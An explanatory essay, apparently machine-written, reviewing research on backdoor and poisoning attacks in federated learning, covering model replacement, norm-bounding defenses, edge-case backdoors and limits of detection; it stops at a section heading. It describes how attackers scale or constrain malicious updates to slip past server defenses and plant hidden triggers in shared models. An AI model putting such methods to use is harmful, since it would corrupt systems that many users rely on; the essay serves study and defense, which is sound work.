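# Rare-input and long-lasting backdoors in federated learning, and whether they overturn the view that poisoning is a small practical threat

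## How federated learning works and how a backdoor gets in

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate parties keep to themselves. The standard example is a phone keyboard that suggests the next word. What people type is the best training data for such a model, but it is also among the most private data on their phones. So the company sends the model to the phones, each phone trains it briefly on its own text, and the company collects only the resulting changes to the model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term and the basic method at Google. By 2019, Google was using federated learning in its Gboard keyboard, and Apple was using it in its own keyboard and in the detector for "Hey Siri", according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent,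 Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

A company that never sees the training data cannot check it. Someone who controls a participating phone can send back a change that plants a backdoor, which makes the model respond wrongly to inputs the attacker chooses while it works normally on everything else. Researchers have argued since 2018 over whether this is a serious danger to systems with millions of users or mostly a laboratory result. Much of the argument concerns backdoors on rare inputs and backdoors that last after the attacker stops participating, both of which depend on how training works.

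### One round of training

The participants are called clients, and the coordinator is called the server. In each round of training, the server picks some clients and sends them the current model. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns the result, and the server averages the results.

For this purpose a model is a long list of numbers, its weights, written w. Client i starts from w and ends at w_i. The difference, w_i − w, is the client's update. If client i trained on n_i examples, and all the clients in the round together trained on n_S, then the new model is

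w_next = w + Σ (n_i / n_S)(w_i − w)

where the sum runs over the clients in that round. This rule is federated averaging, which Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, still list as the most widely used way of combining updates.

Take a model with a single weight, currently 0.50, and three clients:

| Client | Examples | Weight returned | Update | Share of data | Contribution |
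|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.1 | +0.010 |
| B | 300 | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.3 | −0.015 |
| C | 600 | 0.55 | +0.05 | 0.6 | +0.030 |

The contributions add up to +0.025, so the new weight is 0.525. Training on client A's data alone would have put it at 0.60, but A holds only a tenth of the data, so its update moves the shared weight by just 0.01. Real models have millions of weights, and the server does the same sum for each.

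### Who takes part

The server uses only some of the clients in each round because, as McMahan and colleagues found, adding more beyond a certain point gives diminishing returns. In cross-device learning, where the clients are devices such as phones, the fraction is tiny. Avent and colleagues give typical orders of magnitude of a million to ten billion devices in the population, 50 to 5,000 in each round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds before the model converges. A given phone will probably take part at most once in training a given model. Cross-silo learning joins between two and about a hundred organizations, such as hospitals or banks, and most or all of them take part in every round.

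An attacker who controls one phone among a hundred million therefore has almost no chance to act, while one who controls a hospital in a group of ten can act in every round. For cross-device systems, the key figure is the compromised share, M, the percentage of all clients that the attacker controls. If the server picks 30 clients a round and M is 3.3%, it picks one compromised client per round on average; at 0.33%, it picks one every ten rounds. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways to simulate this. In a fixed-pool attack, which the paper calls random sampling, the attacker controls a set of clients and waits for the server to pick one. In a fixed-frequency attack, the attacker appears on a schedule, such as every tenth round. The schedule makes results easier to interpret and slightly favors the attacker.

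### What the server can see

Keeping the raw data on the phone does not guarantee privacy, because an update can itself reveal the data. McMahan and colleagues point out that for a simple model whose inputs are word counts, the non-zero entries of an update can show exactly which words the user typed. However, *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) observes that the server needs only the sums of the updates, not the individual updates.

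Secure aggregation uses cryptography to let the server see only the sum of the clients' updates. *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) describes the main technique, in which each pair of clients agrees on random masks that add up to zero. Suppose one phone's update is 3 and another's is 5, and they agree on the masks +7 and −7. The server receives 10 and −2, which reveal neither update on their own, and adds them to get 8. The full protocol also handles phones that drop out partway through. Newer protocols, such as the one in *DisAgg* (2026), are also designed to reveal only the total.

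Secure aggregation protects attackers as well as honest users, because it combines a malicious update with all the others. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues stress in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) that the server can then neither detect a poisoned update nor trace it to its sender. Some systems don't use secure aggregation, so their servers can inspect each update, but honest updates also differ a great deal because people's data do.

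### Kinds of poisoning, kinds of backdoor

Poisoning is any attempt to corrupt a model through its training. Untargeted poisoning is meant to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs. A backdoor attack is meant to produce the attacker's chosen output on chosen inputs while keeping accuracy high on almost all others, so that nobody looks closer. A test of overall accuracy is therefore the wrong way to look for a backdoor. Sun and colleagues consider untargeted attacks easier to detect, because overall performance drops. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) disagree in *Back to the Drawing Board*, and chose to study untargeted poisoning partly because they think it can go unnoticed for a long time while affecting a large population.

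Some backdoors respond to an artificial trigger. For example, the attacker stamps a small pixel pattern onto a picture, and the model labels it a bird regardless of what it shows. The attacker must tamper with training and then with every picture they want misread. A semantic backdoor responds to a feature of the scene itself. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made an image classifier label cars as birds when the wall behind them had vertical stripes. Nobody has to alter the photograph, so an innocent user can set the backdoor off.

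Backdoors also differ in how often their target inputs appear in honest clients' data. A common-input backdoor targets inputs that appear there regularly. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the attacker tried to make a digit classifier read ordinary handwritten 7s from selected writers as 1s, while honest clients could hold correctly labeled examples of the same 7s. An edge-case backdoor targets natural inputs that are rare in both the training and the test data. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, also tried to get 7s read as 1s, but they used 7s from a different collection, Ardis, written in a style absent from the classifier's training and test sets.

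The difference matters because honest training works against a backdoor. Each honest client with correctly labeled 7s moves the model back toward the right answer, but no honest client corrects it on the odd-looking 7s if none has examples of them. In their 2018 experiments, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the striped-wall backdoor worked better than the one on green cars. They guessed that green cars look more like the honest clients' pictures, so honest updates overwrite that backdoor sooner. In next-word prediction, backdoors on common phrases also faded faster than backdoors on unusual ones. Their image experiments favored the attacker, however, because only the attacker had training pictures with the backdoor feature. They report that the attack still succeeds without this condition, but the backdoor then fades faster.

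Attackers also differ in how much of the client they control. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training data, for instance by relabeling pictures, and the client's software trains on it as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker has full control of the client and can send any numbers as its update. Every data-poisoning attack ends in some altered update, so model poisoning can do whatever data poisoning can. Avent and colleagues conjecture that model poisoning is strictly stronger, though they knew of no formal proof. However, they note that an attacker may be able to feed bad data to many more devices than he can take over.

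In a word-prediction test with about 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues used model poisoning to reach 50% backdoor accuracy (the share of trigger inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output) while controlling only eight participants. Poisoning the data alone required at least fifty times as many. The number was 400 according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5% of participants, or roughly 2,000, according to its results section.

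### Model replacement

Data poisoning did so badly because averaging shrinks a malicious client's update. Suppose client A is malicious and has a tenth of the round's data. It trains a backdoored model whose single weight is 0.90, while the shared weight is 0.50. Its update is therefore +0.40. Averaging multiplies this by a tenth, which moves the shared weight by only +0.04, and the honest clients soon undo it.

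Model replacement, an attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, cancels the averaging so that the attacker's model replaces everyone's. The server will multiply the malicious update by n_i/n_S, so the attacker first multiplies it by about n_S/n_i, which is 10 here. Client A sends +4.0, the server scales it back to +0.40, and the shared weight becomes 0.90.

This works cleanly only if the other clients contribute almost nothing, which is roughly true near convergence, when the model has almost stopped improving. Early in training, the honest clients are all still teaching the model the same basic patterns, so their updates are large, point the same way, and overwrite the backdoor. Late in training, the updates mostly reflect the quirks of individual clients' data, and these can cancel out. For example, if B sends +0.01 and C sends −0.005, their weighted contributions are +0.003 and −0.003, which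 sum to zero.

In the 2018 experiments, one malicious participant selected in a single round was enough to plant a backdoor. Backdoor accuracy jumped immediately to nearly 100% and then declined gradually, while accuracy on the model's main task did not change. The attacker has to be picked late in training and, as Wang and colleagues point out, must know some of the system's parameters almost perfectly. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls this attack, known as model replacement, less realistic in practical systems for similar reasons. Bagdasaryan and colleagues address both requirements. They note that deployed models continue training after they converge, so the late stage can last as long as the model is in use. In their tests, an update too small to replace the model completely still planted the backdoor.

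A server that can measure individual updates can easily notice the malicious one, because it is much larger than the honest ones. In the example, the malicious update is 4.0 and the largest honest one is 0.01, a ratio of 400. In a model with millions of weights, the size of an update u is measured by its length, the L2 norm ‖u‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of its entries. Multiplying every entry by some factor multiplies the length by the same factor, which was 100 in the 2018 experiments for both images and words.

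### Two inexpensive defenses

Norm bounding (also called norm clipping) takes advantage of this by having the server limit the length of each update to τ. If ‖u‖ is at most τ, the server leaves the update unchanged. If the update is longer, the server multiplies it by τ/‖u‖, which shrinks it to length τ and keeps its direction. With τ at 0.1 in the example, the malicious update shrinks from +4.0 to +0.1 and adds +0.01 after averaging, so the shared weight moves to 0.51 instead of 0.90. The honest updates are far below the limit, so clipping doesn't change them.

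The rule takes very little computation, but it limits only an update's length, not its direction. A malicious update that is already short passes through unchanged, and an attacker who participates in many rounds can accumulate small changes to the model. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, so the server cannot measure their length. Each client would have to prove cryptographically that its update respects the limit, and in 2019 Sun and colleagues described doing this efficiently as an open research problem.

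The other defense, weak differential privacy, is adapted from differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the finished model depends very little on any one participant's data. To provide this guarantee, the server clips the updates as above and then adds random noise to their total. A useful guarantee requires a lot of noise, which tends to hurt accuracy. In weak differential privacy, the server follows the same steps but adds too little noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee, in the hope that it will still disrupt whatever is left of a backdoor after clipping.

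### The dispute

Bagdasaryan and colleagues demonstrated their backdoors in 2018. A year later Sun and colleagues, most of them at Google, published "Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?", which reported that norm bounding and a little noise largely stopped the known attacks. Wang and colleagues replied in 2020 with a paper subtitled "Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning", and their evidence was the edge-case backdoor. In 2021 Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of them also at Google, first posted a critique of poisoning attacks at production scale. They found simple defenses sufficient for realistic numbers of compromised clients, though their experiments concern untargeted poisoning. In 2022 researchers on the attack side introduced Neurotoxin, a durable backdoor, meaning one designed to stay in the model after the attacker has stopped taking part.

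## Why skeptics judge the threat to be small

The skeptical case rests on norm bounding, which limits how far a malicious client can move the model in one round, and random client selection, which limits how many rounds that client gets. Sun and colleagues measured the effect of norm bounding on backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues included random selection with far fewer attackers, but they measured its effect on untargeted poisoning. The two papers share an author, Peter Kairouz of Google.

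### Norm bounding against a common-input backdoor

Sun and colleagues trained a digit classifier on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters that records who wrote each one. Each of the 3,383 writers was a client with about 100 digits, so the clients' data differed as real people's handwriting does. The server picked 30 clients each round. The attacker wanted the model to read selected writers' 7s as 1s. With 30 target writers, that came to about 300 images.

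The experiment gave the attacker several advantages: knowledge of the server's limit on update length, training data from the same distribution as everyone else's, and clients that could coordinate within a round. In one version of the attack, the attacker used model replacement without constraining the update's length. In the other, the attacker trained the backdoored model so that the enlarged update stayed within the limit.

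With no defense in place, the attack's success depended largely on the share of clients that were compromised. Sun and colleagues compared shares of 3.3% and 0.33% and found that the attack became less effective as the share fell below 1%. They concluded that an attacker must compromise a large number of clients to have reasonable success. They also mention that a realistic phone system might have ten million clients or more, of which 0.33% would be at least 33,000 phones.

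The attack also became harder as the number of target writers grew from 10 to 20, 30 and 50. One proposed reason is that a model of fixed size can learn only so many exceptions before it gets worse at its main task. The other is that honest clients with correctly labeled 7s from the same writers can correct the model.

"Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?" tested norm bounding, which limits the length of each client's update, with one attacker in every round and limits of 3, 5 and 10. In most rounds 90% of the honest updates were shorter than 2, so even the tightest limit left nearly all of them unchanged. Averaging over 30 clients then shrinks each update about thirtyfold, so a malicious update of length 3 can move the shared model by only 0.1. At that limit the defense stopped the backdoor, and accuracy on ordinary digits hardly changed. A limit of 5 was too loose to stop it, though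 adding a little random noise helped, again with little loss of accuracy. The margin between a limit that works and one that doesn't was therefore fairly narrow, and the paper gives no method for choosing the limit or the amount of noise.

A year earlier, Bagdasaryan and colleagues had tested the same two steps, clipping and noise, with much less favorable results. Their backdoor stayed effective when the attacker controlled at least 5% of the participants in a single round (50 out of 1,000), and settings strict enough to stop it also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

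The task seems to matter a lot here. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports a repeat of Sun and colleagues' experiment, along with tests on text:

| Data | Defense | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EMNIST digits | None | About 88% |
| EMNIST digits | Limit of 5 plus weak noise | 16% |
| Reddit comments, three backdoors | Limit of 10 | About 62%, 60% and 70% |
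| Sentiment140 (tweets) | Limit of 15 | About 43% |
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | Limit of 15 plus weak noise | About 35% |

The EMNIST rows confirm the original finding, but the text rows are much less encouraging for the defense. The limits aren't directly comparable, because the usual length of an honest update varies between models, and a tighter limit on the Reddit model might have worked better. Still, a result on handwritten digits is weak evidence for a claim about phone keyboards. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves call FEMNIST, a version of the same handwriting data that also includes letters, an easy task on which compromised clients have little effect.

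In a 2019 workshop paper, Sun and colleagues concluded only that norm bounding "may be a valid defense for current backdoor attacks". They suggested that an attacker might do better by directly constructing the most damaging update that fits under the norm limit, instead of enlarging a smaller one, or by planning across several rounds. They also left open whether larger models, which have more spare capacity, are easier to backdoor. They tested model replacement attacks that respected the limit and ones that ignored it, on inputs that honest clients could also hold.

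### Untargeted poisoning at production scale

Shejwalkar and colleagues begin with a complaint about numbers. Leading attack papers assumed that an attacker could control up to 25% of all clients, and leading defense papers allowed for up to 50%. Google's Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones. The paper sets out what its authors consider practical instead:

| | Earlier work on untargeted poisoning | Practical range |
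|---|---|---|
| Clients in total | 50 to 100 | 1,000 to 10 billion devices, or 2 to 100 organizations |
| Clients in each round | All | A small fraction of the devices, or all the organizations |
| Compromised share (M), data poisoning | 20–50% | Up to 0.1% |
| Compromised share (M), model poisoning | 20–50% | Up to 0.01%, devices only |
| Poisoned data per compromised client | About as much as an honest client holds | Up to 100 times as much |

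Ceilings of 0.1% and 0.01% on the share of compromised phones would allow a million and 100,000 of them, respectively, among a billion phones. These ceilings come from discussion among specialists and earlier literature, including *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a survey that Kairouz led. They reflect a judgment about how expensive it is to break into phones at scale without being detected, rather than a count of compromised phones, and they assume that the company already keeps out mass fake accounts.

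The paper treats two kinds of attacker as realistic. A data-poisoning attacker corrupts the data on devices once, before training starts, and never sees the model. A model-poisoning attacker breaks into devices, sees the model whenever the server picks one of them, and writes a new malicious update each time. Breaking in allows more damage per device but is harder to do on many devices, so the paper assumes that model-poisoning attackers can control fewer of them.

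Shejwalkar and colleagues designed stronger attacks than those in the literature, because weak attacks would make any defense look good. Their data poisoning attack uses large amounts of mislabeled data. Their model poisoning attack trains the model to increase its error, then adjusts the size of the update to get past the server's defense. They tested these and earlier attacks on FEMNIST with 34,000 clients, CIFAR10 (small color photographs) with 1,000 clients, and shopping records with 5,000 clients. The server picked 25 or 50 clients each round.

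Such low shares of compromised clients are hard to simulate in small populations. At 0.01%, the FEMNIST system has three or four, but the CIFAR10 system would have a tenth of one. FEMNIST is therefore the most informative of the three systems for model poisoning.

The paper claims that even plain averaging, with no defense at all, is highly robust at these shares. The explanation is random selection: in many rounds the server picks no compromised client, and the honest clients train undisturbed. But the paper gives conflicting figures for how well this works on FEMNIST:

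| Attack on plain averaging | Accuracy loss, introduction | Accuracy loss, results section |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning, M = 0.1% | 2 points | About 5 points |
| Model poisoning, M = 0.01% | 10 points | About 2 points |

The starting accuracy also differs slightly, at 83.4% in the introduction and 82.3% in the results. A loss of 10 points is hard to reconcile with "highly robust", especially as the paper elsewhere calls a drop from 85% to 78–82% significant for a production service. The measure of damage is also lenient, because it compares the model's best accuracy in any round with and without the attack. A model that an attacker ruins late in training is therefore still scored on its earlier accuracy. This matters with plain averaging, where a single enormous update can ruin the model.

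The evidence for norm bounding is much stronger. With this defense, no attack within the practical ranges reduced accuracy by more than about one point on any of the three tasks, and in most settings the same held at M = 1%. Two more elaborate defenses, Multi-krum and trimmed mean, did no better at these shares. Multi-krum leaves out updates that lie far from the rest, and trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values for each weight before averaging. Both require the server to compare updates with one another, which takes a lot of computation when a round has thousands of clients. Norm bounding processes each update once, so its computation grows no faster than that of averaging.

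Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested whether damage builds up slowly, by training for 5,000 rounds instead of the 500 in their normal FEMNIST runs. They used the strongest model poisoning at M = 0.1%, ten times the most they consider realistic. Accuracy fell by less than 5 points with norm bounding and didn't fall at all with Multi-krum or trimmed mean, which supports the skeptics' view. The drop under norm bounding fits a known weakness of that defense, which shrinks a malicious update but still adds it to the model, round after round.

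The paper suggests an even simpler measure against data poisoning, which is to cap how much data each client may contribute. Data poisoning had negligible effects when compromised clients held no more than 100 times the average amount of data, even if the server used plain averaging.

For cross-silo learning, the paper relies partly on argument. Data poisoning had no effect in its tests with 50 organizations and plain averaging. The paper does not test model poisoning there and treats it as impractical, because banks and hospitals sign contracts, run professionally maintained software, and would risk criminal liability if they hacked one another. This is reasonable for most such groups, but one dishonest or badly compromised member would take part in every round, so random selection would offer no protection.

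The good results also depend on someone enabling the defense. Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that plain averaging was the only rule used in practice. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, reviewed 14 federated learning platforms and simulators and listed no specific protection against poisoning for 11 of them. Most of the 14 do support differential privacy, which normally begins with clipping, so norm bounding should usually be easy to add.

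### Why the production study left out backdoors

Every result in Shejwalkar and colleagues' study concerns untargeted poisoning, and they give three reasons for the choice:

- **Reach.** Untargeted poisoning affects all users and all inputs. Even a loss of a few points could give a competitor an advantage.
- **Detection.** A small general loss can go unnoticed for a long time. A company that has only ever seen 80% accuracy has no way of knowing that it could have had 85%.
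- **Difficulty.** Damaging the model's answers to arbitrary inputs is a harder problem than damaging a chosen few, and earlier work had not studied defenses against such attacks under production conditions.

Reach and slow detection are good reasons to study untargeted poisoning, but they aren't evidence that backdoors fail. If untargeted poisoning is the harder attack, its failure at M = 0.1% doesn't show that an easier one would fail there too. The paper's appendix comes close to making this point. It cites Wang and colleagues for the claim that relabeling training data is enough to insert a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defenses, and adds that untargeted attacks based on the same method have no effect even on an unprotected system.

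The study therefore has no figures for how accurate backdoors are, on common or rare inputs, or how long they last. Its tests could not have caught a backdoor by chance either, because they measure overall accuracy, which a successful backdoor leaves almost unchanged. The paper cites Sun and colleagues' work on norm bounding for backdoors, but the lowest compromised share in that work was 0.33%. That is more than three times the ceiling that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning, and 33 times their ceiling for model poisoning.

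The gap comes partly from how researchers test defenses. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe model poisoning as mainly untargeted and observe that researchers often evaluate defenses against it separately from defenses meant to remove backdoors. A defense can therefore do well against one kind of attack without ever being tested against the other.

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) briefly addresses backdoors, calling them "much weaker than untargeted attacks" because they affect only a subset of inputs. Like the earlier production study, with which it shares two authors, Virat Shejwalkar and Amir Houmansadr, it tests only untargeted poisoning. "Weaker" here means that fewer inputs go wrong. That doesn't establish whether a defense can stop the attack, and the harm depends on which inputs the attacker chose.

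Khan and colleagues do add evidence about scale. They tested untargeted poisoning on StackOverflow, a collection of programming forum posts, with 342,477 users as clients and 50 clients in each of 1,500 rounds. The poisoning had no effect, even on plain averaging. The population is about ten times as large as the largest in the earlier study, and the result supports the claim about random selection better than the conflicting FEMNIST figures do.

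### Whether random selection also protects against backdoors

The skeptics' best argument is probably the one from random selection, which is more general than the measurements behind it. The server picks clients without knowing what they will send, so an attacker with 0.01% of the clients gets the same few chances to send an update whether they want to ruin the model or plant a backdoor. Norm bounding then limits what each update can do, whatever the goal. In Sun and colleagues' setup, with a norm limit of 3 and 30 clients holding equal amounts of data, one malicious update moves the model by at most 0.1. Ten such updates move it by at most 1 in total, even if they all point in the same direction.

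However, the rounds between those chances don't affect all attacks equally. An untargeted attack has to keep accuracy down on inputs that honest clients train on regularly, so every round without an attacker repairs some of the damage. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of a backdoor on 7s that honest clients also hold. If no honest client holds the target inputs, no honest training example directly contradicts the backdoor, and a few chances might be enough. The two limits together cap how far an attacker can move the model, but neither paper measured how far it has to move before it gets a handful of unusual inputs wrong.

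Chen and colleagues come closer to a direct test. They reran six backdoor attacks, including edge-case backdoors and Neurotoxin, and a larger set of untargeted attacks on image, text and tabular data. The server used plain averaging with no defense, but it selected clients at random, and the attackers could not enlarge their updates. The clients also had unequal data, computing power and connections. The researchers averaged each backdoor's success rate over the last tenth of training, because the rate can vary widely between rounds and may be unusually high in the final one.

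Under these conditions, the attacks' performance became less stable and varied more between data sets. Several attacks that had looked consistently strong in idealized tests lost their effect or clearly hurt the model's performance on its main task, which would make them easier to notice. Chen and colleagues conclude that idealized tests often overstate the risk of poisoning.

This supports the skeptics' view that random selection weakens attacks, but it doesn't show how much it weakens backdoors in production. Chen and colleagues simulated only 100 clients, 1% to 10% of them malicious, and ten clients took part in each round. Even a lone malicious client returned about once every ten rounds, whereas a given phone in a large cross-device system will probably take part once at most. If an attack succeeds in this simulation, those frequent returns may be the reason. A failed attack might also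 do better if the attacker enlarged their updates as far as the server's limit allows.

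## The case from rare inputs: edge-case backdoors

Norm bounding and random selection limit how far an attacker can move the shared model, so they protect it only if a working backdoor lies beyond that distance. Wang and colleagues argue that the distance to a backdoor can be short, that rare inputs are the best targets, and that a server will struggle to find the backdoor afterward. They offer a theorem about the distance, two propositions about detection, and experiments on five tasks.

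### What counts as an edge case

Let P_X be the distribution of the inputs a model normally meets. A set of labeled examples, D_edge, is a p-edge-case set if

P_X(x) ≤ p for every example (x, y) in D_edge,

where p is small but greater than zero. The condition restricts only the input x. The label y can be anything, so the attacker is free to attach a false one. For a classifier that has seen many planes but none in the colors of Southwest Airlines, a photograph of a Southwest plane is an edge case, whether its label is "airplane" or "truck".

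P_X(x) makes more sense as a density, meaning how crowded the region around x is with ordinary inputs, than as the chance of drawing one exact input, which for photographs is practically zero even when the subject is common. "Attack of the Tails" uses it as a density to check the Ardis digits, which come from Swedish church records of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The paper models how ordinary digits are distributed in the internal values of a classifier trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The Ardis digits fell at much lower densities than MNIST's own test digits.

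One conference reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper objected that almost any pictures from outside MNIST would pass this check, and that the construction of edge-case sets was loosely defined. The same reviewer asked how edge-case backdoors differ from semantic ones, such as Bagdasaryan and colleagues' cars in front of striped walls. The two types overlap a great deal, since the feature that triggers a semantic backdoor can also be rare. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) treats them as one type.

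The definition excludes p = 0, which means inputs that never occur. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research that found such out-of-distribution inputs easier to detect than inputs from the tail of the distribution. A good edge case is therefore rare enough that honest clients seldom hold it, but still a normal instance of the task. The boundary is blurry in the paper's own experiments, because CIFAR-10 contains no Southwest planes and their frequency in that data is therefore zero. Wang and colleagues still count them as in-distribution because they are real planes that a model would normally classify correctly.

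### Why rarity helps, and three ways to use it

Honest clients do little to correct a backdoor that targets rare inputs, because few or none of them hold correctly labeled examples of those inputs. Their training can still disrupt it as a side effect, since the model uses the same weights for every input.

Rarity also makes the attacker's task easier. The attacker wants the model to give false answers on D_edge but correct ones on the ordinary data, D, so that the attack goes unnoticed. These aims conflict with everyday handwritten 7s, because the model must label some 7s "1" and very similar ones "7". If the 7s are in an unfamiliar style, the model can learn the false label as an exception.

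Wang and colleagues test attackers with different degrees of control:

- **Black-box attack.** This is data poisoning. The attacker mixes mislabeled edge cases with correctly labeled ordinary examples, and the client's normal software trains on the mixture.
- **Projected gradient descent (PGD).** This is model poisoning. The attacker trains the backdoored model but keeps it within a fixed distance of the model that the server sent out. Whenever training carries it too far, the attacker pulls it back to the boundary and continues.
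- **PGD with model replacement.** The attacker also enlarges the update to cancel the averaging, but starts with one so small that it stays within the chosen distance even after enlargement. This requires an estimate of how much data all the clients in the round hold together.

PGD is close to the stronger attack that Sun and colleagues suggested in 2019. The attackers in these experiments act independently, though the researchers expect colluding attackers to do better.

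### How close a backdoored model can be

The theorem starts from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that a trained model gets them wrong. Nobody has found a general way to make neural networks immune to them. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a network with this weakness has a backdoored version with similar weights.

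Their proof covers fully connected networks, in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W_l, and then replaces negative results with zero (an operation called ReLU). No layer may lengthen the vectors that pass through it. Suppose that for every edge example, some alteration shorter than ε makes the network give the attacker's label. Then there is a second network that gives the attacker's label on the unaltered edge examples and the old answers on all the ordinary data. It differs from the original in one layer only, and the size of the difference is limited:

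‖W_l − W′_l‖ ≤ ε √|D_edge| / ρ

Here |D_edge| is the number of edge examples, and ρ is the smallest singular value of a matrix X. This matrix has one row for each example, ordinary or edge, listing the values that enter layer l when the network processes it. ρ is close to zero when some row is almost a weighted sum of the others, so that the layer can hardly treat that example separately.

The proof constructs the new layer as follows:

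1. Feed an altered edge example into the original network and record what layer l produces. The later layers turn this into the attacker's label.
2. Require the new layer to produce the same result from the unaltered example. The later layers stay as they were, so the attacker's label follows.
3. Require the new layer to produce its old result for every ordinary example.
4. Solve these requirements, which are linear equations in the layer's weights, and choose the solution that changes the weights least.

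No layer lengthens vectors, so a change to the input that is shorter than ε is still no longer than ε when it reaches layer l. The changes across all the edge examples have a combined length of at most ε√|D_edge|, and solving the equations divides this by ρ at worst.

For example, if ε is 0.1, ρ is 5 and there are 100 edge examples, the bound is 0.1 × 10 / 5 = 0.2. With 400 edge examples, it would be 0.4. The bound is stated for the operator norm, the most that a matrix can stretch a vector of length 1, but the same steps bound the L2 length that a server would clip. In Sun and colleagues' setup, with a limit of 3 and 30 clients, one malicious update could move the shared model by 0.1. Moving it by 0.2 would then take two malicious updates, if honest clients did nothing to reverse them. The values of ε and ρ are invented, but they show why a short distance would be a problem for the skeptics.

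The proof also gives a lower bound on how much the weights must change. The new layer must shift its result for an edge example without changing the result for any ordinary example. If an edge example and an ordinary one are almost the same at that layer, only a large change in the weights can separate them. Suppose the result for the edge example has to shift by 0.05. The weights must change by at least 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 if the nearest ordinary example is 0.5 away at that layer, and by at least 0.05 / 0.01 = 5 if it is 0.01 away. This supports choosing inputs unlike the ordinary data, although the bound applies only to backdoors built by this method.

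### What the theorem leaves open

The equations are guaranteed to have a solution only if the rows of X are independent, or equivalently, if XXᵀ is invertible. X has one row for each example and one column for each value that enters the layer. A matrix can't have more independent rows than columns, so the layer must take in at least as many values as there are examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, while the last layer of the network that Wang and colleagues trained on it takes in 512 values. The earlier convolutional layers are wider, but each reuses the same few weights across the whole image, and the theorem doesn't cover them.

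Another reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper doubted the condition because the values inside real networks are usually highly correlated. X then has far fewer independent rows than its size suggests, and the upper bound becomes vacuous. Even if the rows are just barely independent, ρ may be tiny. With ρ at 0.05 instead of 5, the bound in the example rises from 0.2 to 20, for a layer whose weights have a norm of at most 1. The reviewer accepted the proofs as valid and kept a positive rating, and the published version keeps the condition.

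A backdoored model may well exist nearby even when the theorem's condition fails, though the theorem doesn't establish that one does. The theorem requires every answer on ordinary data to stay exactly the same, whereas a real attacker can tolerate a few extra mistakes.

A larger problem is that such weights can exist without an attacker being able to move the model to them. Under the paper's definition, a network has a backdoor if some other set of weights would make it misbehave in the required way, so even an honestly trained network can have one. An attacker would need every client's data to construct the weights in the proof, but federated learning keeps that data on the clients' devices. A real attacker has to reach such weights through a series of updates, which the server may clip and will average with honest ones.

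This weakens the paper's broadest theoretical claim, that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples. The claim holds for a defense meant to ensure that no backdoored version exists near the model, but a server only has to keep training from reaching one. Norm bounding is meant to do that, and the theorem counts against it only if a backdoored version is close compared with how far the attacker's clipped updates can move the model.

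### Whether a server could find the backdoor

If prevention fails, the server might inspect the finished model for backdoors. Wang and colleagues model this as deciding whether the trained network matches a function that labels every input correctly, across all inputs whose entries lie between 0 and 1. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. They add that the result may already be known.

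The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. In the network, each satisfied clause contributes 1 and each unsatisfied one contributes 0. The last neuron adds up these contributions, subtracts one less than the number of clauses, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. With three clauses, satisfying all of them gives 3 − 2 = 1, while satisfying two gives 2 − 2 = 0. The "correct" function g is zero everywhere, so the network disagrees with g somewhere exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for finding every such disagreement would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

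NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Unless P = NP, no fast method works on every network, but one may still work on the networks that federated training produces. Software routinely solves many large 3-SAT problems, even though 3-SAT is NP-hard in general. The comparison with g is also unrealistic, because a server that had g would not need to train a model. It is stricter than a search for backdoors too, because any ordinary mistake counts as a disagreement. The CIFAR-10 model in these experiments started with 77.68% accuracy, so it mislabeled more than a fifth of the test pictures before any attack.

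*Planting Undetectable Backdoors* (2022) later obtained a stronger result for a narrower class of models, those trained with random Fourier features. This method feeds randomly chosen transformations of the input into a simple learner. Under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient test can tell a backdoored model of this kind from a clean one, even given the full model and its training data. However, the attacker in that construction tampers with the random choices of the whole training process, which a client in federated learning doesn't control.

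A server can also watch for suspicious inputs while the model is in use. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) focuses on this approach because backdoors can be undetectable when the defender has to judge the model as a whole. But edge cases would be hard for such a check to catch, because they are genuine photographs or sentences with no added trigger.

### A mistake in the second detection result

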